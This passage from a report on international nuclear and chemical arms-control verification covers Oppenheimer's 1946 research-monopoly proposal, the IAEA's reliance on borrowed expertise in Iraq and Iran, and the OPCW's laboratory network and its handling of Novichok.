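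Oppenheimer narrowed the monopoly further by calling for complete openness. Only the agency could experiment with explosives, but it would have to tell everyone what it found and run an education programme so that people understood it. He considered this essential to good research. He said progress comes when people read or hear about a problem, become excited, have an idea and ask to work on it, so they need the information before anyone can foresee who will use it well. Most of the world's scientists would never join the agency, but it could recruit from all of them if they knew what it was doing.

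This was also Oppenheimer's answer to the worry that a monopoly would stagnate. An outsider with an idea about explosives could not test it, but could bring it to the agency. The arrangement would work only if the agency's staff were willing to spend time on other people's ideas, including ones that conflicted with their assumptions about what was safe, and Oppenheimer didn't say who would make them do so.

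### What the UN commission adopted in 1947

That summer, working groups of the commission spent three months turning the discussion into six papers. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported that the papers amounted to a plan for an agency with sole control of all dangerous atomic activities. The agency would own all atomic ores and fuels and make the final decision on what military research to outlaw. The Soviet Union refused to help write the papers because they were based on Baruch's plan.

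The commission put the results into its second report, which it adopted at meetings on 10 and 11 September. The Soviet Union rejected the report and Poland abstained, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947).

The second report kept the substance of Baruch's demand on weapons. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists research and development on atomic weapons as "prohibited to nations and persons". The ban therefore covered private firms and individual scientists as well as governments, whereas Oppenheimer had spoken mainly of forbidding national agencies.

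A ban on research is broader than a ban on experiments with fuel, and somebody would have had to decide what it covered. If Press was right about the agency's powers, the agency itself would have decided whether a physicist's calculations broke the rule. Unusually for a regulator, it would have both done the research and ruled on which research others could do.

According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission index, the second report made military reservations subject to inspection and provided for courts or other officials to issue warrants for searches of private or restricted places. Inspectors could have used these powers against a hidden weapons laboratory, but they would still have needed some reason to suspect one.

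In its resolution *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (4 November 1948), the UN General Assembly approved the second report's specific proposals as part of "the necessary basis" for effective control. The Assembly also expressed deep concern that the commission had reached an impasse. The research ban did not take effect with this approval, because no agency could start work until governments had ratified a treaty.

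### When the authority would have learned about weapons

Even with a treaty, the authority might have waited years before it could study a bomb. Under the main rule for the transition, set out in the last part of the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States and other members would give the authority all their practical and theoretical knowledge of a field when it began work there. Until then, it would get only the information it needed for planning.

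The authority would have taken control of raw materials and soon set up laboratories to study nuclear physics and the technical problems it expected to face. The consultants wrote that the authority would not need the technical information about weapons in its earlier phases if the negotiators left research on explosives until a late stage.

The consultants sorted the secrets using a classification that a committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, had given the Manhattan Project in December 1945. The committee had recommended releasing one class at once and a second eventually, and withholding a third unless there was effective international control. The third class covered information directly related to making weapons and running production plants. The consultants found that UN delegates could discuss the plan without anything from the third class. They would need only facts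 that were already public, others from the first class, and perhaps a third of the items in the second.

The United States would meanwhile have kept the bomb laboratory. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists Los Alamos among the assets whose closure or transfer needed careful scheduling, along with ore supplies, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the stocks of bomb material and bombs. The consultants said that some assets would have to close, some would go to the authority and others would need counterparts abroad, but they did not say which would happen to Los Alamos. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

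The consultants believed that the order of most steps would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it worked. For explosives, that belief is hard to reconcile with their main reason for the research. If the authority needed to study bombs to tell dangerous work from safe work, it would have had trouble drawing that line until it could study them. It would have had to ask the Americans, for instance, whether a denatured fuel was really harmless. The Americans knew more about the subject than anyone else, but they had an interest in how much they disclosed. The consultants saw part of this problem and warned that a "too cautious release of information" might prevent the authority from ever getting started.

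American weapons work continued while the diplomats talked. In July 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, told Congress that it was establishing proving grounds in the Pacific for routine tests. On 17 May 1948 Truman announced that the agency had tested three weapons "of new and improved design" at Eniwetok Atoll, according to its *Fourth Semiannual Report to the Congress*. The UN commission admitted deadlock in its third report, dated the same day.

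### The Soviet objections and the Western reply

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet view of the second and third reports a month later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). As in 1946, he wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come first, and he argued that a control system made sense only to enforce it. He accepted inspection of atomic plants as a supplement to the ban. When critics said that a country might break such a ban, he replied that a country might break any treaty.

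He also objected to the agency itself, calling it "a sort of international trust" for producing atomic energy, under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. Soviet delegates also complained that the United States could always count on a majority of votes in it. The Soviet Union had proposed a different body in June 1947. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it would have investigated mines and production plants, kept accounts of atomic materials and looked into suspected violations, while governments kept their plants.

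Gromyko's charge was about ownership and votes, but it also applied to research, because whoever controlled the agency would have controlled the only lawful research on atomic explosives. The timetable gave Moscow a further reason to object. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, would have had to give up weapons research for good, while the United States, which already had one, would have kept Los Alamos until a later stage that the parties had yet to negotiate. The agency would eventually have shared what it knew with everyone, but a Soviet government that expected the plan to break down halfway had good reason to fear being left without a bomb.

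In a later United Nations debate, a speaker defending the majority plan replied that the plan would treat all countries exactly alike. The speaker said it would remove the nuclear fuel from American weapons, and the UN commission, not Washington, would declare when one stage had ended and the next could begin. The speaker also attacked the Soviet alternative, arguing that if nations kept the dangerous plants and materials, no inspection system would be stronger than "the good faith and intentions" of their owners.

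This was a fair answer to the charge that the United States would have permanent privileges, but it did not remove the Soviet Union's risk during the transition. Having outsiders judge each stage would have helped if Moscow had trusted them. The powers that had sponsored the commission met again in 1949, and the report on their talks that October attributed the disagreement to sovereignty, which the Soviet Union put first and the majority ranked below world security.

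Whether a research monopoly was practical also depended largely on who would own the nuclear fuel. If the agency owned all of it, nations could not experiment with explosives unless they stole fuel or mined it in secret, so a ban on weapons research would need little further enforcement. Under the Soviet proposals, governments would have kept both fuel and plants, and inspectors would also have had to check each laboratory for banned research.

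### A lead that depended on the ban

Under Baruch's plan the authority would have led the world in atomic explosives because nobody else could lawfully compete. One or two laboratories that might go ten years without a new idea could not have kept up with Los Alamos, which had just produced three new designs. But if Los Alamos closed or passed to the authority, the same small effort would have been the best in the world. Baruch's demand that the authority be "the world's leader" was therefore easy to meet in this field. To lead in raw materials and detection, where Oppenheimer proposed no monopoly, the authority would have had to do better work than everyone else.

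The monopoly on research would have kept the authority ahead only of governments that obeyed the ban. The authority existed to catch governments that broke it in secret, but such a government could have put thousands of people to work on bombs and would soon have known more than the authority's small staff. The monopoly could not have prevented this, and might have made it worse, since a secret programme would have had so little lawful research to overtake.

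Watching the fuel, as Oppenheimer advised, would have limited the damage, because secret theorists could have made only limited progress without uranium or plutonium to experiment on. If the authority had kept sound accounts of these materials, it could have tolerated being behind on some points of bomb design. If a country had a hidden mine and reactor, the most urgent task would have been to find them. Research on explosives would have helped only indirectly, by showing how much material was worth looking for.

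He ended his testimony with a test for the whole American plan. The plan's main purpose was security, he said, but people could judge its soundness by how much freedom it left for research, because no scheme based on "forbidding enquiry and learning" could survive in the end. His own ban came close to passing this test, since it forbade only experiments with dangerous amounts of fuel and left everyone free to think, calculate and read the results. The American working paper failed it outright. The rule the commission adopted in September would have passed or failed depending on how the agency interpreted "research".

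## How the IAEA stays competent without weapons research

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest existing body to the authority proposed in 1946, but it does no research on nuclear weapons. It relies on borrowed expertise, the knowledge a control body gets from member states' laboratories, seconded staff and outside scientists rather than from its own research. The consultants of 1946 expected an agency that only inspected to fall behind very quickly. The IAEA has been inspecting for more than sixty years, and its record, which includes a serious failure in Iraq and a long dispute over Iran, is the best available test of that prediction.

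### What the agency may do and what its staff may know

The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and applies safeguards, the accounting, inspection and sampling used to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its authority to inspect comes from safeguards agreements with individual states (IAEA, 2025, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*). It can also help verify disarmament if governments ask and its Board of Governors approves. It does not own the world's uranium or run enrichment plants, and a country does not need its licence to build a reactor.

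Most of these agreements exist because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promise in return not to help any other country make them.

That last promise limits what the agency's staff can learn. The treaty does not mention the staff, but most of them come from countries without nuclear weapons, and many go home after a few years. If a weapon state taught all the inspectors how to design a bomb, it would risk passing the knowledge to those countries and would probably break its own secrecy laws. The agency restricts design information to a few people, mostly from weapon states. When Libya handed over bomb designs in 2004, the agency sealed them and they went to the United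 States. The authority proposed in 1946 would have studied explosives and published its findings, but the IAEA has to keep such documents away from most of its own inspectors.

The agency is free to do other research. It plans to install a small particle accelerator at its laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, for work on materials, medicine and cultural heritage. It estimates the cost at €10.9 million over 2026–2030 and has yet to find the money for the first two years. The agency also studies inspection problems, such as how to safeguard small modular reactors and the sites in Finland and Sweden where operators will bury used fuel.

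### Where the expertise comes from

The Seibersdorf laboratories analyse nuclear material and environmental samples. In 2022 they acquired a large mass spectrometer, a machine that sorts atoms by weight and can measure the uranium in a single speck of dust. According to the IAEA, inspectors submitted about 11 per cent more samples in 2022–2023 than in the previous two years, and demand for single-particle analysis has risen significantly. The agency plans to meet this demand by keeping its present instruments running and getting more outside help.

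That help comes from the Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of laboratories that member states run and the agency approves. Summerscales (2026), in *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*, counts 18 of them outside Austria, including one at Los Alamos.

Governments also run support programmes, through which their own laboratories develop instruments and methods for the agency. The IAEA tells them what it needs through a list of priorities and a two-year development plan, and it tracks the share of its priorities that they take up. These programmes give the agency influence over much more research than it could afford to fund itself. But it can't order a government to work on a problem, so problems that interest no donor may have to wait.

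Los Alamos has been the IAEA's most important single source of instruments. The physicist Bob Keepin set up its safeguards programme in 1966 after two years at the IAEA. His group worked on nondestructive assay, which measures nuclear material by its radiation, so that inspectors don't have to send samples to a laboratory. In 1971 the group designed a briefcase-sized, battery-powered detector that could locate nuclear material and measure uranium enrichment. It was standard IAEA equipment for years. Marc Ruch, who directs the training programme, told Los Alamos National Laboratory that most of the inspectors' tools and techniques were developed there.

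Since 1980, every new IAEA inspector has had to take a two-week course at Los Alamos within a year of joining, and more than 1,000 have done so. Summerscales says they practise on real plutonium and on uranium of every grade, taught by people who developed the equipment or know it best. Trainees also tell the instructors about problems in the field, and some later join the Los Alamos group. Ruch wants courses on new reactor fuels to be ready before inspectors encounter those fuels in working plants.

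The course supports part of the 1946 argument, since inspectors learn things from handling plutonium that they could not learn from a manual. But they get this experience in two weeks at another organization's laboratory, and they learn to measure bomb material without learning to design a bomb.

The IAEA depends on staff and advisers who have worked in national programmes for expertise in weapons design. It can hire citizens of weapon states or ask governments to nominate specialists for a particular inspection, as it did in Iraq. These people can tell their colleagues that a document looks like a serious bomb design, but often cannot tell them why.

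### How the agency analyses a swipe

Enriching uranium scatters particles too small to see, which settle on walls and machinery and are very hard to clean off. To check whether anyone has enriched uranium in a workshop, an inspector puts on fresh gloves, opens a sealed kit, wipes a surface with a small square of cotton and seals the cotton in a bag. Inspectors usually take several swipes from the same place so that more than one laboratory can test them.

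The bag goes to Seibersdorf, where staff give it a code that conceals where it came from and check it for radioactivity. A reporter for Dawn watched this work on swipes from Iraq before the 2003 war. After a week of preliminary tests on some of the ten samples, the staff had found no suspicious uranium or plutonium. A technician was examining one swipe with an electron microscope that could identify a picogram of uranium, which is a trillionth of a gram.

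The laboratory, or one in the network, then measures the proportion of uranium-235 in individual particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent. If a country has declared nothing above 5 per cent, a particle with 60 per cent needs explaining. Analysts in Vienna compare the laboratories' results with each other and with the country's declarations, and the agency asks the government about anything that does not fit.

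A government may have an innocent explanation for what inspectors find. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand equipment. The agency's laboratory work was good, but the agency could test this claim only because Pakistan, where the equipment originated, agreed to supply parts for comparison. The results largely supported Iran's account.

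### Money and staff

The agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. Member states held the total at its 2025 level, which the IAEA says is 3.8 per cent a year less than it first proposed. The agency employs about 2,500 people, only a few hundred of them inspectors.

With these resources, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The agency checks much less than the consultants of 1946 thought necessary, and before 1991 it checked too little. It manages with far fewer people than they thought inspection would take, partly because it checks less and partly because cameras, seals and remote sensors now do some of the monitoring.

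### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had a research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that inspectors went there twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These occupied little more than a quarter of the site.

Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium on the same site. It had started work on several methods after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, and it got furthest with electromagnetic separation. This method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of uranium-238, so the two can be collected separately. The machines, called calutrons, had helped to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States stopped using them for enrichment soon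 after the war because other methods were cheaper.

Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion. Iraq was building a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, with room for 70 separators in its main hall, and a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. At full capacity, Tarmiya could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. Only eight separators were running when the war began in January 1991, and Iraq declared that it had produced about 600 grams of uranium in total, enriched to an average of 4 per cent.

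Iraq also made about six grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Half came from fuel it had secretly irradiated in a reactor the agency was inspecting, and half from fuel the agency had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Thorne adds that nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium had never been reported to the agency. Under the 1946 plan, that uranium alone would have proved a violation.

### How the calutrons were recognized, and by whom

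After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The first team arrived in May 1991 and included enrichment and weapons specialists supplied by governments. At Tarmiya it found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. Iraq said the site had made transformers, but the inspectors saw an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets that did not fit that explanation. They could rule out centrifuges and missiles, the uses intelligence agencies had suggested during the war, but they left without knowing what the site was for.

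More information arrived over the next few weeks. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and driving them away. An Iraqi defector who claimed to be an electrical engineer described a huge electromagnetic separation project. According to Thorne, veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron programme studied the photographs the first team had taken at Tarmiya.

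Thorne does not name the veterans. A history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant where the wartime calutrons ran, says that one of its chemists, John Googin, reviewed the inspection photographs and quickly identified where Iraq was trying to build separation plants. He was a plausible person to ask, because his first job at the plant, in 1944, was to recover uranium-235 that had not ended up where it was supposed to, as Jasny recalls in the memorial tribute *John M. Googin*. But Jasny does not mention Iraq, and the Y-12 account is celebratory and wrong on at least one point. It says missiles destroyed the sites after Googin found them, but Davis and Kay report that air raids had already destroyed both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat during the war. Googin's part is likely but not certain, and the defector and the photographs of the discs may have mattered just as much.

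The second team went looking for the discs, which were parts of the calutrons' magnets. Iraqi officials kept the team out of one military camp for three days while they emptied it. On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove round the camp and photographed nearly a hundred trucks loaded with equipment. Iraq declared the programme on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspectors arrived.

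Swipe samples helped expose what Iraq still denied. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, says that laboratory analysis of dust and other samples, some of it done in the United States, played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories. Uncovering the whole programme took much longer. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, notes that major revelations followed General Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995, more than four years after inspectors had gained the right to go anywhere.

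### What had been lacking in Iraq

The failure was partly one of knowledge. Davis and Kay write that the IAEA, national intelligence agencies and independent experts had all overlooked electromagnetic separation. But the basic science was not secret. A writer in the Los Angeles Times (1991) had a 1958 book that described calutrons in detail and explained how to overcome the main difficulties.

The United States had built more calutrons than anyone, and its analysts made the same mistake. According to a September 1991 New York Times report, reposted by the Wisconsin Project as *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, they had discounted the method because it had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s. This is a problem for the 1946 argument, because the country that led the world in nuclear technology was no better than the inspectorate at anticipating how Iraq would cheat.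 Its lead may even have misled its experts, who assumed that nobody would choose a method they had abandoned.

The consultants could fairly reply that the method had changed. Iraqi engineers had added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-aided manufacturing, and they designed the machines to run more than half the time. Davis and Kay say that failing to allow for such gains was an important reason experts underestimated the method. A laboratory that had tried to build a calutron with 1980s electronics might have noticed the gains. But it would have had to be deliberately thinking like a cheat, because no laboratory trying to advance enrichment would have spent money on calutrons.

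Lack of authority and information was the larger problem. The agency's routine safeguards covered only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, not the buildings next door. The agency could in principle have requested a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country, and no member of the treaty had given it a reason to do so in Iraq. Its directors' policy was not to work with intelligence agencies. Even an inspector who knew everything about calutrons would have had no right to enter those buildings on a routine visit. Once inspectors could go where they liked, they worked out the programme's outline within weeks, using knowledge that other people had preserved.

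That access had followed a military defeat, which no inspectorate can count on. The reforms of the 1990s tried to give the agency some of the same powers in peacetime. Hans Blix, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1997, told Onderco (2016) that the experience of Iraq had prompted the reforms. Inspectors began taking swipes routinely, and the agency began accepting intelligence from governments. From 1997 countries could sign an additional protocol, under which they report more of their nuclear activities, including some research, and let inspectors visit undeclared sites. At the end of 2025, 144 countries had one in force.

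None of these reforms gave the agency a research programme on enrichment or weapons. Governments evidently concluded that it had lacked information and rights, though they also had their own reasons for not wanting it to study bombs. Blix thought cheating was still possible after the changes. He said in remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) that no inspection system could guarantee the absence of small research efforts or small facilities.

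### The evidence on Iranian weapons work

In Iran, the IAEA had to judge evidence about bomb design, the subject it is least free to know about. In 2005 a member state gave it a large collection of documents that seemed to come from a secret Iranian programme. They dealt with uranium processing, high explosives and changes to a missile's nose cone that would have let it hold a nuclear warhead.

The agency published its analysis in an annex to its November 2011 report. By then more than ten countries had contributed information, including purchasing records and travel details. The agency added findings from its own inspections and interviews. It had also met a foreign expert who seemed to have helped Iran with a system for setting off explosives. A member state said the expert had spent much of his career working on the same technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme.

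To assess such material, the agency needed people who understood how explosives compress the core of a bomb. Few people learn this outside a weapons programme, so the agency had to rely on staff from weapon states and on advice from governments. Some of those governments had been accusing Iran for years and had supplied many of the documents.

Iran called the documents forgeries. It also complained, with some justification, that it could not answer evidence it had not properly seen. The countries that had supplied much of the evidence would not let the agency give Iran copies. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency until 2009, had been wary of the documents because of this restriction and because he doubted that anyone could prove they were genuine.

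Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who had been a senior inspector in Iraq, criticized the 2011 report on different grounds, arguing that most of its evidence was old and that its claims about more recent work had very little support. He was particularly sceptical of the claim that Iran had tested explosives in a steel chamber at Parchin, a military site. He thought the chamber was unsuitable for such tests, but other specialists publicly disagreed. An agency with its own weapons laboratory might have settled the argument by experiment, whereas the IAEA had to decide which outside experts to believe.

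Even so, the main obstacles at Parchin were access and legal authority rather than knowledge. The agency asked to visit the building in early 2012, and satellite pictures then showed Iran altering the site extensively. Iran did not allow sampling until September 2015, when its own technicians took the swipe samples while the agency monitored them. The agency concluded that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. Safeguards agreements concern nuclear material, but a test with explosives and ordinary metal may involve none, and Iran maintained that the agency had no right to investigate such work.

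In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003 and carried out some activities afterwards. It found that this work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some of the technical skills required. The agency found no credible sign of such work after 2009, and its Board then closed the matter.

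It reopened in a different form in 2018, when Israel removed a large archive of weapons documents from a warehouse in Tehran and shared it with the agency. This time inspectors could test some of the leads themselves. They took swipe samples at several places that Iran had never declared and found uranium particles. The agency does this kind of sampling well and without help from weapon designers. A positive result is also much harder to dismiss than a document, because it does not depend on trusting whoever supplied the tip.

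In November 2024 the Board asked for a full account of the open questions. In its response, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA concluded that three of the undeclared places had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Establishing this had taken more than twenty years, mostly because Iran had withheld answers and access.

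Access became much worse after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the IAEA's Director General (2025) told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the unaffected facilities but that full inspections had not yet resumed. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) at the same meeting urged the Board to give the agency a clear mandate now that earlier Security Council resolutions were back in effect. By the time of the Director General's statement of June 2026, the region was again in conflict, negotiations were under way, and the agency was offering to verify any resulting agreement. Research on explosives would not have given the agency's inspectors access to the damaged plants.

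### Dependence on a few states

Critics of borrowed expertise worry more that a few governments can shape what the IAEA knows than that it knows too little. An American weapons laboratory trains all the IAEA's inspectors and designed most of their tools. The IAEA's weapons specialists come mainly from five countries, and much of its information about secret sites comes from national intelligence agencies with their own policies.

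The IAEA also depends on its member states for money. In a statement to the Board, the EU complained that more than half of them had not paid their contributions, including some of those that owe the most. In May 2026 the EU put the outstanding amount at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members had to pay for 2025. A large contributor can weaken the inspectorate by paying late, without disputing its findings. An agency with frontier laboratories would cost far more and be even more vulnerable to late payment.

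The best reply is that the agency contradicted the United States, its most powerful member, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States justified the invasion partly by claiming that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and it gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency examined them, consulted outside experts and told the Security Council in March 2003 that they were not authentic. It also doubted the American claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for enrichment. The agency was right on both points without doing any weapons research of its own.

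Spreading the work among countries also makes it hard for any single government to falsify a result, because laboratories in different countries can test swipe samples from the same spot without knowing where the samples came from. Weapons expertise is harder to spread this way because so few countries have it and they don't share their reasoning.

It is also easier for the IAEA to check evidence than to notice that nobody has offered any. Before 1991 no government gave the agency information about secret work in Iraq. Davis and Kay suggest that Washington's leaning towards Iraq during its war with Iran may have made things easier for the Iraqis. An agency that relies on tips will tend to miss violations by countries that its informants would rather not accuse. The remedy is to collect more information independently, from satellite pictures, trade records and published science, and a laboratory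 for bomb research would add little to this. The IAEA now has a division that collects such information.

Borrowed expertise can also run out. Googin was 69 in 1991 and died less than three years later. If Iraq's programme had come to light in 2005, far fewer people who had run a calutron plant would have been left. The knowledge survived because the United States had employed one of its wartime chemists for almost fifty years, not because anyone had planned to keep it available for inspectors. The IAEA lists keeping a skilled workforce and "critical institutional knowledge" among its main challenges for 2026–2027, but it can do little to preserve knowledge that only its members have.

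The five weapon states are freer to lend the IAEA their experts because the agency does not police their weapons programmes and inspects only the civil facilities they offer. They also want to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which gives them a reason to help. A body that tried to control frontier AI, by contrast, would have to borrow much of its expertise from the same companies and governments whose most advanced work it was supposed to check.

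## Expertise in the chemical weapons and test-ban organizations

Two other arms control treaties rely on technical secretariats, the permanent professional staffs that carry out verification, and neither secretariat develops the weapons it looks for. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Both borrow much of their expertise from national laboratories, as the IAEA does. The 1946 claim that inspectors must be researchers is much stronger for the OPCW than for the CTBTO, because a chemist can invent a poison that no inspector has heard of, while a nuclear explosion shakes the ground in much the same way regardless of who designed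 the bomb.

### How the OPCW identifies a chemical

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids anyone to make or use any toxic chemical as a weapon, including poisons not yet invented. Routine inspections cover fewer chemicals, because they rely on three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the worst agents, such as sarin and VX.

Inspectors in the field usually test a sample with two linked instruments. A gas chromatograph separates the chemicals, and a mass spectrometer breaks each one into fragments and sorts them by mass. Software then searches for the pattern of fragments in the OPCW's library, the Central Analytical Database. This is quick and reliable for chemicals in the library, but a new poison has no match. A 2012 report by the OPCW's outside advisers, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, called this a technical weakness in detecting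 the return of chemical weapons, because inspectors could not analyse unlisted poisons without sending samples to other laboratories.

Member states run those laboratories, and the OPCW designates the ones it trusts. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 in 24 countries. Most belong to armed forces or defence ministries, among them Porton Down in Britain, the Russian army's research centre and Iran's Defense Chemical Research Laboratory.

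A laboratory keeps its place by passing proficiency tests, which the OPCW holds twice a year. One laboratory prepares samples, the others try to identify what is in them, and another marks the answers. Participants don't know which chemicals to expect, and the possibilities are practically endless. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes one round at Lawrence Livermore in California, where chemists had fifteen days to identify any suspect compounds in six samples.

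The OPCW may suspend a laboratory and stop sending it real samples unless it earned three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. Laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania had each scored a C or worse since 2024, so even well-equipped government chemists find the tests hard.

These tests partly solve a problem that the consultants of 1946 thought only research could solve. The secretariat can find out whether a laboratory is competent without being better at chemistry than the laboratory, if someone it trusts knows what went into the samples. It still needs a good laboratory of its own to run the tests, and OPCW (2026) notes that a Dutch accreditation body has certified its laboratory for this.

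The system is expensive and slow to extend. By 2012, fifteen years after the Convention came into force, no designated laboratory had analysed a real sample for the OPCW. Biological toxins are harder to test for than ordinary chemicals. The secretariat has run exercises on them since 2016, and its second trial test, on ricin, ended in March 2026, when there was still no official test, according to OPCW (2026).

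### The OPCW's own research

The OPCW opened a laboratory and equipment store in a rented building near The Hague in 1996. It outgrew the building and in May 2023 inaugurated a replacement, the Centre for Chemistry and Technology. The OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology* says the centre does research to strengthen verification, alone or with outside laboratories and universities. The centre also trains people from member states and tests equipment.

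The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a limited research mandate. Its chemists work on identifying and measuring poisons, not on inventing better ones. This is close to the research on detection that Oppenheimer proposed to the UN in 1947.

Governments chose to fund the €33.5 million building entirely through voluntary contributions rather than the regular budget. The European Union gave €8.1 million, the United States about $7 million and Canada 10 million Canadian dollars. China gave $30,000, and Russia is not on the OPCW's list of donors. There is no evidence that the donors direct the centre's work, but a body that wanted to do much more research would have to raise the money from a small group of governments.

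SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, wanted the centre to build up a worldwide network of laboratories beyond the designated ones and to involve industry in its projects. The centre would then spend more of its effort organizing other people's research.

### What states may know and the secretariat may not

The Convention lets states make small amounts of the worst agents, those in Schedule 1, for medical research and research on protection. According to Chemistry World, this includes the agents most recently added to the schedule. A country may hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Military chemists use them to test masks, antidotes and detectors, and so learn how an agent behaves and what traces it leaves in soil or blood. The OPCW can check the quantities, but it has no right to everything the chemists have learned.

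The secretariat relies mainly on the Scientific Advisory Board to keep up with scientific developments. The board's 25 scientists serve as individuals, not as government delegates. OPCW (2021) describes it as the only advisory board with its own provision in a disarmament treaty, and states take no direct part in its discussions with the Director-General. That independence helps the board give candid advice, but its members rely heavily on published science and cannot make a government disclose a secret chemical agent.

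### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents called Novichoks during the Cold War, and Western specialists were writing about them by 1995. In 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, published a memoir that included what he said were their structures. Kelle (2022), who used to work at the OPCW, traces what the organization did about the agents in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*.

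The Scientific Advisory Board looked at the subject in 2011. Publications disagreed about the structures, and no published data showed which were right. Soviet journals and patents from the 1960s and 1970s described some similar compounds but did not connect them with weapons. In 2012 the board reported that it had too little peer-reviewed information to make a technical assessment.

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Eight days later Britain publicly identified the poison as a Novichok. It then invited an OPCW team, which took its own samples and sent them to designated laboratories. The laboratories independently found the same chemical that Britain had reported, and on 12 April the OPCW published a summary that did not use the word Novichok.

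That May, in the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018), the Director-General asked member states to share anything they knew about the chemical. He told them that no state had ever declared it, that it was not on any schedule and that no peer-reviewed paper contained information about it. The board delivered its advice on 3 July, three days after a second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, which killed a woman.

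The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed in October 2018 to add two families of agents to Schedule 1, and Russia made a rival proposal in November. These were the first attempts to add nerve agents to the schedules since the treaty began, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019). The OPCW's Executive Council accepted the first proposal and rejected Russia's. Russia then objected to one decision and Burundi to the other, which sent both proposals to the full membership. The members adopted the first proposal and a modified version of Russia's together on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW 2019).

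Novichoks therefore took about 25 years to get from Western publications to Schedule 1. Part of the delay came from not knowing which published structures were real. The OPCW's chemists could have settled this by making and measuring the suspected compounds, and they could then have added the fingerprints to the library. Scientists at one designated laboratory showed in 2016 that such work was feasible when they made a tiny amount of a related compound and published its mass spectrum. But an international agency that synthesized suspected nerve agents would also have produced knowledge that a poisoner could use.

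Another part of the explanation is that some governments knew more about Novichoks than the board did and chose not to raise the subject. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later released, the US State Department told its diplomats not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's book. A better laboratory would have made the secretariat less dependent on such governments, but it could not have made those governments willing to act.

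Procedural steps took up the last 23 months, after the board had reported. Only a member state can propose a change to the schedules. Kelle notes that in April 2018 some delegations asked the secretariat to prepare one, without realizing that a state had to make a formal request. By then the main facts were public, so more research would not have made much difference.

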